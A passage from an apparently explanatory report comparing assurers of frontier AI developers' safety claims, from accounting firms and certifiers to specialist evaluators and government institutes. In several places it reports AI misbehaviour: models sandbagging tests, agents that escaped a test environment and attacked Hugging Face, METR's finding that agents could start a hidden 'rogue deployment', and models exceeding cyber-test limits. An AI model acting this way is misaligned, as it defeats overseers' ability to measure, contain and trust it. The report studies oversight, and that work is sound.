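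In the joint offering from AIUC and the AICPA, the accountant gives a formal opinion on the company's controls under the attestation standards, and the certification adds the technical testing that Desai describes. A customer could learn from the SOC 2 report that a company restricts access to its data, and from the testing whether an attacker could trick the agent into handing that data over. This combination seems sensible for a company that sells agents.

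### Four levels of assurance for frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier developers, but no profession has adopted them as binding rules.

At AAL-1, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system. The auditor can query several versions of the model, read the model's written reasoning and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. The auditor also gets a limited amount of internal information, but takes the company's statements "largely at face value", including those about training. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests. An AAL-1 audit cannot detect a gap between the company's documents and what staff did, so it is poorly suited to checking the claim about completed tests. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000.

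An AAL-2 audit lasts months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditor gets partial access to the system's internals, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and interviews with staff across several departments. It also reruns some of the company's tests, and it relies mainly on this direct evidence. It still has to assume that its samples are representative and that nobody at the company is actively deceiving it. The proposal calls for accredited auditors at this level, with cooling-off periods for people who move between auditor and developer. It also recommends creating an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, which suggests that no suitable programme existed in January 2026.

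AAL-3 would give auditors full access to every model, including its internal workings, and the authority to examine any decision over several years. They would watch major training runs as they happened, and somebody other than the developer would pay them. These conditions should expose most concealment. The auditors would still have to assume that at least one of them was honest and competent, and they would have to trust their monitoring equipment, which a developer could compromise to deceive them.

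At AAL-4, several independently chosen teams would inspect facilities at short notice, verify the hardware and offer bounties to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat. An entirely new method of evasion could still succeed. Assurance at AAL-3 or AAL-4 might cost several million dollars a year.

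For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend at least AAL-1 for every frontier developer and want the leading ones to reach AAL-2 soon. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by early to mid-2026 and that, if large investments began soon, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

The names could easily cause confusion. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 "limited assurance" and AAL-3 "high assurance", while accountants describe reasonable assurance as high but not absolute. An accountant's level applies to one claim, which might be very narrow, whereas an AAL describes how deeply the auditor has looked into the developer. Reasonable assurance that a developer finished its tests is therefore very different from AAL-3.

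### Rules for specialist technical auditors

No professional standard comparable to ISAE 3000 appears to bind specialist technical auditors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025), which describes the practices of the AI developers that make up its membership, states that prescribed standards "do not exist at this time". Voluntary standards exist, such as the one SecureBio reports against, and Brown mentions that an association of algorithmic auditors is developing a code of conduct. But a tester can ignore a voluntary standard without losing a licence. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that inspects American audit firms.

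The missing rules affect which jobs testers can combine. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between confirming a developer's tests, testing the model by independent methods, and supplying expertise or staff the developer lacks. A group that helped design a bioweapons test one year and confirmed its results the next would face a clear self-review threat under the accountants' code. No comparable rule requires a technical auditor to disclose the earlier job or turn down the later one, though its contract or its own policy may.

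Results from different testers are also hard to compare. The Frontier Model Forum admits that, without technical standards, assessors differ in how they design and analyse their studies. Two honest groups could reach different conclusions about the same model because one made more attempts or wrote better prompts.

A careful specialist may still use stricter methods than any standard would demand, and some publish enough detail for other experts to criticise their work. But an ordinary reader can't rely on every specialist to meet a minimum standard.

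A specialist could in principle use ISAE 3000, but it would need partners trained in assurance and a firm-wide quality system, which are both expensive for a small nonprofit. In some places it may also have to avoid the word "assurance". Danielle Supkis Cheek of the audit software company Caseware told the Journal of Accountancy that the term is often regulated, and that her company calls its own product an "evaluation report" for that reason.

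### Three conclusions on the same claim

The table applies three of these standards to the claim about completed tests. The wording is invented, but it follows the form each standard would produce.

| Standard | How the conclusion might read | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| ISAE 3000, reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, the developer's statement that it completed the tests required by its safety framework before release is fairly stated, in all material respects." | Whether the tests could detect a dangerous ability, and whether the framework should have required others |
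| ISO/IEC 42001 | "The developer's management system for the development and release of AI models conforms to ISO/IEC 42001." | Whether staff followed the procedure for this release, and how the model behaves |
| AAL-2 | "We reproduced a sample of the developer's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for this model." | Tests outside the sample, undisclosed models and sophisticated fraud |

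If staff ran one required test on an earlier version of the model, an accountant giving reasonable assurance would probably notice when tracing the test to its log. The certifier would notice only if it sampled the records for this release. The AAL-2 auditor might get a different score when rerunning the test on the released model, if that test was in its sample.

A model can also deliberately perform badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer's claim would still be true, because staff did complete the tests, and the accountant could properly confirm it. An AAL-2 auditor would look for sandbagging and might warn readers that the scores understated the model's abilities. That warning would be much more useful to someone worried about what the model can do than confirmation that every test finished on time.

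### When the developer writes the criteria

An assurer needs suitable criteria because it concludes only whether the claim meets them. A developer's own safety framework could lack any of the five qualities that ISAE 3000 requires of criteria. A framework that ignores hacking is probably incomplete, because the omission could affect readers' decisions. If the developer set the danger threshold just above a score it had already seen, the criteria are not neutral. A requirement for "appropriate testing" is unreliable, since two competent assurers could apply it to the same records and disagree.

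The IAASB lets assurers presume that criteria are suitable if they come from law, or from a recognised body of experts with a transparent process, unless there are signs that they aren't. Sustainability assurers can often use such established criteria. For AI, according to Brown, most criteria are written for the particular engagement, and the assurer has to judge whether they are suitable. Illinois will require large developers to have a framework and an annual audit, but each developer writes its own framework, so an assurer probably couldn't presume that its contents were suitable just because the law requires one.

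ISAE 3000 lets a developer write the criteria, but they are unsuitable if they would result in a misleading claim or assurance report. Suppose a developer deletes the hacking test from its framework a month before release, then announces that it completed every required test. The announcement is true, but many readers would assume that the tests covered hacking. The assurer should ask the developer to disclose the change or narrow the claim, and refuse the work if the developer won't. If the assurer discovers the problem after starting, it has to consider withdrawing. If it continues, it must give a qualified or adverse conclusion, or none at all.

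Readers also need access to the criteria. If the list of required tests is in a confidential annex, the assurer could report to the developer's board or a regulator, but the public would not know what the conclusion meant. Under ISAE 3000, an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the people who will rely on the report chose or helped choose the criteria. For frontier AI, that would mean involving customers, insurers or the public in writing safety frameworks.

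Accountants have mostly tried to work with whatever criteria they can get. Supkis Cheek describes a "scope negotiation", in which the company being assessed first considers which risks it wants to guard against, and this later helps determine the criteria. Europe's first audits of online platforms lacked technical criteria, so each audit firm developed its own. The AICPA and its Canadian counterpart urge accountants to help develop criteria for AI, according to a summary of their report by the NYSSCPA, New York's society of accountants. Accountants would bring useful experience of what an auditor can verify, but they would also be shaping work they hope to sell.

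Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, would have auditors check the developer against regulations and the industry's best practices as well as its own policies, and choose their own measures where necessary. Technical specialists are well placed to do this. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a methodology review, an expert might ask whether a biology quiz measures the ability to build a weapon or just general knowledge of microbiology. An accountant would not need to consider that question to confirm that the developer gave the quiz.

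### The Accord's missing definitions

In November 2026 Desai, Schellman's chief executive, criticised the White House Accord for not defining who qualifies as an outside auditor or evaluator, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She argues that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments "with vastly different levels of rigor and objectivity". Her example is a firm that agrees to a narrow scope, tests controls it helped design and issues a favourable report.

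Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, as her article discloses, and was the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation. Schellman could meet such requirements more easily than many small testing groups, so she has a commercial interest in them. But her description of the gap is accurate. The Accord requires the assessor to be independent and external but defines neither term, so it would allow a tester with no professional code as well as a firm bound by the accountants' code.

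The Accord has a similar problem with criteria. The assessor has to judge whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company that built the controls decides what was intended, so the assessor could confirm that a weak control worked as designed. The forthcoming minimum standards for internal controls might help, but they do not cover the assessors. A company could therefore meet every deadline using an assessor that follows no professional standard.

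## The independence, expertise and access of today's AI assurers

The assessors a company could choose under the White House Accord differ widely in what they know about AI, who pays them and how much a developer will let them see.

### What accounting firms sell

By June 2025, Deloitte, EY and PwC all planned to sell AI assurance. They hoped their reputations in financial audit would win them the work, according to Kissin's *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (2025), which compares the opportunity to assurance on environmental and social figures, from which accountants had profited. PwC's British firm was already checking whether some clients' chatbots answered accurately or showed bias.

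Accountants now sell a wide range of services as AI assurance. CPABC's *The trust problem with AI*, an article for Canadian accountants, mentions PwC Canada's Assurance for AI and Deloitte's British and Australian firms, which check whether clients' algorithms comply with regulations. It describes a market that runs from consulting to independent assessment. Kissin found that some British "assurance" amounts to light-touch advice, and that AI developers themselves provide most of the assurance sold in Britain.

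The service Deloitte expanded in August 2026 combines several of these roles. According to Help Net Security's *Deloitte strengthens AI governance to support trusted enterprise adoption*, Deloitte will help a client write its AI strategy, redesign its controls, and assess what its AI does. It also works with technology providers and large cloud companies to build controls into AI products. If Deloitte designed a developer's controls and then gave assurance on them, it would face a self-review threat. The accountants' independence rules should prevent this, but a reader who sees Deloitte's name in a safety report may not know whether the firm gave advice or a formal conclusion.

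Most of these services are for companies that use AI, such as a bank that wants to know whether its chatbot is reliable. Confirming a frontier developer's claims about its own model is harder. Pragasen Morgan, who leads technology risk at EY in Britain, told Kissin that none of the Big Four was ready to give complete assurance over an AI model, even though he had a commercial reason to sound more confident. He said that models change over time and do not always respond in the same way, and that a firm could face large liabilities if a product it had assured went wrong. But he was speaking in 2025, and about whole models. An accounting firm would take on much less risk by confirming only that a developer completed its required tests.

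The accounting profession's case for itself rests mostly on independence and experience with controls. In *Building Trust in AI* (2025), the Center for Audit Quality argues that these qualities and rigorous professional standards set public company auditors apart from other assurers. The centre represents those auditors, so its argument is partly promotional. The paper describes AI assurance as work on a company's governance policies, controls and regulatory compliance.

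The CPABC article, first published by the national accountants' body CPA Canada, is more modest about accountants' role. It calls it "naïve" to think that accountants will provide these services alone, and predicts that their teams will include AI engineers, scientists and lawyers.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, sets a higher standard. He told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match the development team's in every role, and that it can't audit a role it lacks. To meet this standard, an accounting firm would have to hire or borrow many people whom AI developers also want to employ. Few specialist groups would meet it either, since most are tiny compared with the companies they examine.

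An accounting firm's other business with a developer could also compromise its independence. A firm that audited the developer's accounts, resold its models or helped customers install them could lose income by reaching an unfavourable conclusion.

### Accenture's two relationships with Anthropic

The appointment of Accenture, a consulting firm, at Anthropic illustrates this problem. The embedded evaluators come from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, and Anthropic pays for their work directly, according to CNBC (2026). Anthropic said it did so because the work was urgent and nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluation. It thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

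Accenture also has an arrangement with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release about the evaluation mentioned the potential conflict. A damaging report from Faculty could make those tools harder to sell, so the arrangement would count as a self-interest threat under the accountants' code. DeAngelo's argument about size offers some reassurance, because Accenture has many other clients who might leave if it hid a serious problem, but a small testing group would have no tools to promote.

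Embedding auditors in a company probably makes them more likely to discover a false claim but less eager to report it. Chiodo says that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents would be as useless to them as none. But he also worries that auditors with a desk, a badge and an invitation to Friday drinks will make friends with the staff and find it harder to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the setup was a recipe for "cultural capture".

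### How specialist technical auditors pay for their work

METR employs fewer than 50 full-time staff. CNBC reports that in August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Its supporters include philanthropic foundations, wealthy individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct.

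METR accepts free use of the companies' models for research, engineering and evaluations. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this free access and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. A developer that disliked a METR report could stop inviting METR back, even though it could not cut METR's fee.

So far METR has published unwelcome findings and still received invitations. For its first Frontier Risk Report, described in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to information about how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. OpenAI asked for METR's help again that summer.

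Dependence on donors could create a different suspicion. People who give money to study catastrophic risks from AI may already think those risks are serious, so a sceptical reader might expect METR to exaggerate them. That reader should find a clean report from METR especially convincing. Birnbaum and Stegner's students corrected for expected bias in a similar way when they adjusted a price estimate upwards because it came from the buyer's friend.

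Apollo Research, by contrast, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly, as part of building a field that resembles larger, established industries. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, has grown from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced $40 million in new funding in August, according to CNBC. Money from clients or investors can pay for more testers. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report.

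Developers usually have the stronger position in negotiations, whoever pays. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said companies can "almost dictate terms" to evaluators. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

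### METR's review of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR to examine what had happened. The review is a useful case for judging a specialist's independence because METR disclosed the terms of the work in unusual detail.

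Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI set the dates their review would cover. The agreed questions were about how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. The review did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the security breach went, or whether the company's planned fixes were adequate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, took part under a contract with METR.

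METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. That amount is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for the cost of a whole AAL-1 audit. METR could hardly have done the same analysis without the credits.

**Access.** OpenAI first allowed the team two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts of the agents' activity, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI provided a much fuller one on the third visit. In all, they reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

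To check that the final set was complete, the team took a random sample of 100 messages between agents and tried to trace each to its author. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. An accountant would recognise this as a sensible check on a client's records. But the team could not collect data directly from OpenAI's systems or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

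For a thorough investigation, METR wants investigators to be able to interview staff, read complete records, run every model involved and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Many transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. An accounting firm would struggle to justify having an employee under investigation sort through the evidence. The reviewers had few alternatives in the time available, as they acknowledge.

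Their expertise also had limits. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes Greenblatt's later comment that the field lacks "good approaches" for understanding what many AI agents are doing when they work together. An accounting firm would presumably have found that work at least as difficult.

METR and Redwood published their 91-page report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited the team to 30 direct excerpts from the models' reasoning. The team's private report to OpenAI had contained more than 100, and the public report paraphrased some of the others. According to a statement at the front, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

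OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the team changed some of the report's emphasis and tone in response. In a footnote, they say they worried that developers might stop inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. Readers of assurance reports rarely learn about such pressures, so the disclosure makes the review more trustworthy in one way, though it also reveals a weakness.

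The review gave no assurance on OpenAI's account of the incident, because Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and confirming its claims was outside their scope. Both reports came out on the same day, so some readers probably assumed that METR had endorsed OpenAI's version.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

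Korbak wrote on 8 October that OpenAI had told him, verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the true reason was his repeated warning that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that the remaining staff would conclude that they could lose their jobs for working closely with outsiders.

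OpenAI gave its account the next day in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described in an open letter. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

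*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a passage in which the Wall Street Journal's sources said OpenAI accused the three researchers of giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation. OpenAI told the newspaper that the misconduct went further than that, but declined to discuss the details publicly because it generally keeps employment matters private. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it had good grounds for firing them.

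The dispute could weaken outside assessments even if OpenAI was right. An assessor relies on staff to explain the records and to mention any it doesn't know about. CNBC reports that Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that somebody would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Staff who don't know what they are allowed to tell an assessor will probably say too little. A written agreement on what they may share would protect both them and the company's secrets.

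### The assessors OpenAI has since contracted

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Their terms differ considerably, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes.

| Assessor | What it will examine first | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect this | A team of six for four months. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material |
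| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results | METR sets its own priorities within that run, but the scope is narrower than it had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
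| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

Apollo has better terms on redaction than METR had in August. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may tell readers how any redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still report the refusal.

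The independence of Goodfire, a research company that studies the internals of AI models, is harder to judge. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but a possible buyer is still a very valuable contact for a young company. Helping OpenAI debug its training is also closer to consulting than to assurance.

Mother Jones criticises the arrangements because OpenAI can often approve the members of an assessor's team and choose which staff they speak to. The article discloses that Mother Jones's parent company has sued OpenAI, but Apollo's own announcement supports the point about which staff assessors can speak to. OpenAI says in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that the assessors will see some of the same internal resources as its researchers, including source code and training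 data, and that this is only the first phase. This is much more access than outside testers had a few years ago, when many could only send questions to a finished model.

All three dismissed researchers consider the terms a retreat from Sam Altman's promise of access similar to an employee's. Balesni recalled that during his last week at the company, he saw outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all, given what Altman had already promised.

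OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or provide more evidence for them. The new agreements should provide more evidence, but thezvi observes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. All four could therefore do their work without anyone confirming that OpenAI had completed the tests its safety framework requires.

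### Government institutes and the case for public auditors

Government institutes take no fees from developers, and some have shown considerable technical skill. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) investigated ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI's team found two previously unknown security flaws, which they at first thought were useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time. This account comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), and OpenAI had a reason to publicise a successful collaboration.

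*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, examined when governments should do such work themselves. It compared auditing in nine settings, including aircraft safety, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were severe or poorly understood, claims were costly to verify, or auditors needed sensitive information. Private auditors did most of the work on company accounts, which are numerous and less dangerous.

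They derive a procedure for policymakers from these cases. Policymakers first judge how critical the audit is, based on the same features of the risk and the information. A critical audit calls for a public body or a government-appointed auditor, because an auditor chosen by the company may be lenient in the hope of being chosen again. Policymakers then ask who has the skills, staff and access, or could build them efficiently. A government office might be able to audit a handful of frontier developers, but it could never test every radio device on the market.

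Stein and colleagues therefore propose dividing the work in AI. They want public bodies directly involved in tests that concern critical risks and require deep access to a model, such as checking whether it can help build a weapon. Private auditors could examine a developer's governance and run standard benchmarks, while the government would accredit them and set quality rules. Under this division, an accounting firm could confirm that the developer completed its required tests, and a government institute could examine the most dangerous results.

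Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that the government of a country like the United States might need hundreds of auditing staff, with up to a dozen auditors collecting evidence on a single threat. At the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses complex medical products directly, technical specialists make up more than 70% of auditing teams. A government that paid far less than the AI companies would have trouble recruiting a similar share of specialists.

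Stein and colleagues use case studies to show how governments have arranged audits, but they did not measure how well those audits work. They assume an audit will be effective if the auditor's qualities suit the risk. Most of their argument for public auditors depends on how critical advanced AI is, which they say is unclear. The events of summer 2026 have probably strengthened that argument.

Public auditors have conflicts of interest too. CNBC reports that President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and does not want to impede an industry that is driving the economy. An institute that answers to such an administration would not depend on developers' money, but it might hesitate to publish a finding that could delay an important American product. It also needs developers' cooperation, because its agreements with them are voluntary.

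### Liability and outside inspection

Morgan's comments to Kissin suggest that fear of liability is already making accounting firms cautious about AI. Their caution could protect readers from careless conclusions, but it might also lead the firms to accept only narrow, low-risk engagements. A small nonprofit has much less money to lose in court, and its main incentive to be careful is its reputation. Governments are usually hard to sue.

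Specialist technical auditors have nothing as formal as the accountants' peer review or the certifiers' accreditation. Several have adopted AEF-1, the voluntary standard under which SecureBio disclosed its shortened test of Astra. Under AEF-1, evaluators answer questions about the conditions of an evaluation and any conflicts of interest. This helps readers notice a problem, but nobody visits the evaluators to check their answers.

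Evaluators can also make serious mistakes. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had reported incidents in which its models acted beyond the intended limits of a cybersecurity test. OpenAI attributed the incidents to the partners' test settings and controls, combined with the models' growing abilities. It is encouraging that the partners reported the incidents themselves, but before giving an evaluator a model with weakened safeguards, a developer or regulator would want to know how well the evaluator can contain it.

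Licensing could fill part of this gap. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, has proposed that governments license independent verification organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. In July 2026, two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes the idea. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could become dependent on large developers for revenue and start "rubber-stamping". Freedman is not a neutral judge of the bill, because Fathom helped to draft it. But if the government could withdraw licences, specialists would risk losing their licence as well as their access.

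The table gives a general picture of each type, and individual organisations can differ a lot from it.

| Type | Expertise | Independence | Access | Liability | Outside inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large accounting firms | Strong on records and controls. They need outside experts to assess model behaviour | Detailed rules, but the client pays and may buy other services | Depends on the contract. The firm must qualify or withhold its conclusion if it gets too little evidence | High, with enough money to make a lawsuit worthwhile | Professional inspection or peer review, though rarely by AI experts |
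| Specialist technical auditors | Strong on model behaviour, usually weaker on formal assurance | METR refuses developers' money, while others accept it. Most need developers' goodwill | From a few days to several months, within limits the developer sets | Low for small nonprofits | Little beyond voluntary disclosure |
| Embedded consultants, such as Accenture | Specialist AI staff within a much larger firm | Anthropic pays Accenture, which also promotes its tools | Similar to an employee's | Depends on the contract, but the firm has money to pay | No dedicated scheme |
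| Certification bodies | Strong on management systems | The client pays, but impartiality rules forbid consulting on management systems | Documents, interviews and samples of records | Depends on the contract | Accreditation, where the certifier has sought it |
| Government institutes | Strong on security and weapons risks, but short of staff | No fees from developers, but exposed to political pressure | Early access to some models under voluntary agreements | Usually low | Government and legislative oversight |

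## Experiments comparing assurers of sustainability reports

Most experiments comparing assurers of sustainability reports follow the same plan. Researchers invent a company and tell participants about its sustainability report and an assurer's conclusion on it. Some participants learn that the assurer is an accounting firm, and others that it is a different kind of assurer. The researchers assign participants to these groups at random, so if one group believes the report more, the assurer is the most likely reason.

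Many of the experiments also vary whether the assurance is limited or reasonable, so an experiment with two assurers has four versions of the materials. Researchers can then test whether the accounting firm does better on average across both levels (a main effect) and whether its advantage is larger at one level than at the other (an interaction).

### Accountants against consultants

Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart (2009), in *Assurance of sustainability reports*, asked MBA students at Australian universities, as stand-ins for typical readers, how reliable they found the environmental and social information in a sustainability report. The students considered the information more reliable if somebody had assured it. On average, neither the type of assurer (accountant or specialist consultant) nor the level of assurance (limited or reasonable) made a significant difference.

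However, the type of assurer and the level of assurance interacted significantly. The students had more confidence in a report checked by a top-tier accounting firm than in one checked by a consultant with reasonable assurance, but not with limited assurance.

A careful reader should respond in roughly this way, since a reputation for honesty matters more when the work is thorough. But one interaction in one experiment is weak evidence, and a later German experiment did not find the same pattern.

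Financial analysts read company reports for a living and may have firmer views about who should check them. In *Impact of assurance and assurer's professional affiliation on financial analysts' assessment*, Pflugrath, Roebuck and Simnett (2011) asked analysts from Australia, the United States and Britain to judge the credibility of corporate social responsibility (CSR) reports, which cover mostly the same topics as sustainability reports. The reports had either no assurance, assurance from professional accountants, or assurance from sustainability consultants.

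Overall, the analysts found a report more credible if it had assurance, and more credible still if an accountant had provided it. But the preference for accountants came from the Americans, while the Australian and British analysts saw little difference between the two professions. A preference that appears in one country out of three is hard to interpret, but it suggests that accountants cannot count on the same advantage everywhere. Analysts also gave more credence to companies in industries where assurance was common.

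In *ESG Reporting and Investor Confidence*, Pyzoha and Ballou describe an experiment that could help explain why investors might prefer one assurer to another. It compares a firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) with a non-CPA firm that has expertise in the subject. It also varies whether the assurer discloses that its own environmental specialists worked on the engagement. If that disclosure raised investors' confidence in the CPA firm, accountants could make up for a weaker technical reputation by telling readers about the experts on their teams.

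Their summary describes this design but gives no results, so it isn't yet evidence for either type of assurer. It does mention the benefits of assurance "particularly when the assurance provider is a CPA firm". Ballou holds a professorship named after Ernst & Young, which sells such assurance.

### A large effect among German bank directors

The strongest evidence that accounting firms have an advantage comes from Germany. For *Assurance on CSR reports*, Quick and Inwinkl (2020) emailed one randomly chosen director at each of the country's 1,384 registered banks and received 109 usable responses. The respondents had worked in banking for an average of more than 25 years.

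Each director read a description of a fictitious engineering company and two years of its accounts, and learned that it had published a CSR report. For one group, nobody had assured the report. The other four groups read a limited or reasonable assurance conclusion from either a Big Four accounting firm or a technical control board. These boards inspect products, check cybersecurity and safety, and issue certificates, so they resemble certification bodies more than consultants. The directors then rated how far they would rely on the CSR report and how likely they were to lend to the company, recommend its shares or buy some themselves.

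| Assurance on the CSR report | Reliance on the report (1 to 7) | Likelihood of lending | Likelihood of recommending shares | Likelihood of buying shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.32 | 39.0% | 30.5% | 32.9% |
| Technical control board, limited | 3.44 | 41.3% | 28.2% | 29.6% |
| Technical control board, reasonable | 4.62 | 64.4% | 50.3% | 48.7% |
| Big Four firm, limited | 5.00 | 71.9% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
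| Big Four firm, reasonable | 5.62 | 80.4% | 62.4% | 64.9% |

Across both levels of assurance, reliance averaged 5.30 with the accounting firm and 4.14 with the technical control board (p = 0.002). The likelihood of lending was 76% with the accounting firm and 55% with the board. The level of assurance had a somewhat smaller effect, with reliance averaging 5.12 for reasonable assurance and 4.39 for limited assurance (p = 0.020).

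Because one group saw no assurance, the experiment also gives some indication of whether a less trusted assurer is better than none. Limited assurance from the technical control board raised reliance by about a point. But directors who saw it were only about as willing to lend as those who saw no assurance, and slightly less willing to recommend or buy the shares. The groups were too small to show that this assurance did harm, but it doesn't seem to have helped the company much.

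Quick and Inwinkl found that the directors already had more trust in auditors in general, rating them 5.04 out of 7 and technical control boards 3.70. So the result may depend on how Germans regard these boards, and a more respected specialist might do better. The experiment also compared a Big Four firm with an alternative, so it can't separate the effect of the accounting profession from the effect of a famous brand. Quick and Inwinkl accept that a smaller accounting firm might not have the same advantage.

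The answers also don't show whether the Big Four name convinced the directors that the report was true or only reassured them that they could sue a rich firm if it wasn't. Either belief could affect how far they said they would "rely" on a report.

A more serious problem is that Quick and Inwinkl had to exclude 40 of their 109 directors, leaving 69. Thirty wrongly answered whether anyone had assured the report, and another ten misidentified the assurer. Judging from the published averages, about 49 of the remaining directors had seen an assured report, compared with 86 before the exclusions. The group shown limited assurance from the technical control board fell from 18 people to about nine, whose low ratings account for much of the accounting firm's lead. With reasonable assurance, the accounting firm was a full point ahead on reliance, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.119).

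The exclusions also make the effect look bigger than it would be among all readers. If the excluded directors ignored the assurer, the average difference across everyone who was sent an assured report would be a little over half as large. Many people who skim a real report will never notice who signed it.

### The 2026 experiment in Egypt

The type of assurer mattered less to students than to the German bankers. Quick and Inwinkl report that Shen, Wu and Chand (2017) tested postgraduate finance students in China and found that it had little effect on their willingness to invest.

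*Investors' Reaction to Sustainability Disclosures Under Varying Assurance Levels and Assurer Types* (2026), a more recent experiment with Egyptian students, concludes that the level of assurance is "the dominant factor" in how investors react and that the type of assurer has no significant effect of its own. It advises regulators to focus more on defining the levels clearly than on assurers' credentials, and says managers don't have to limit themselves to audit firms.

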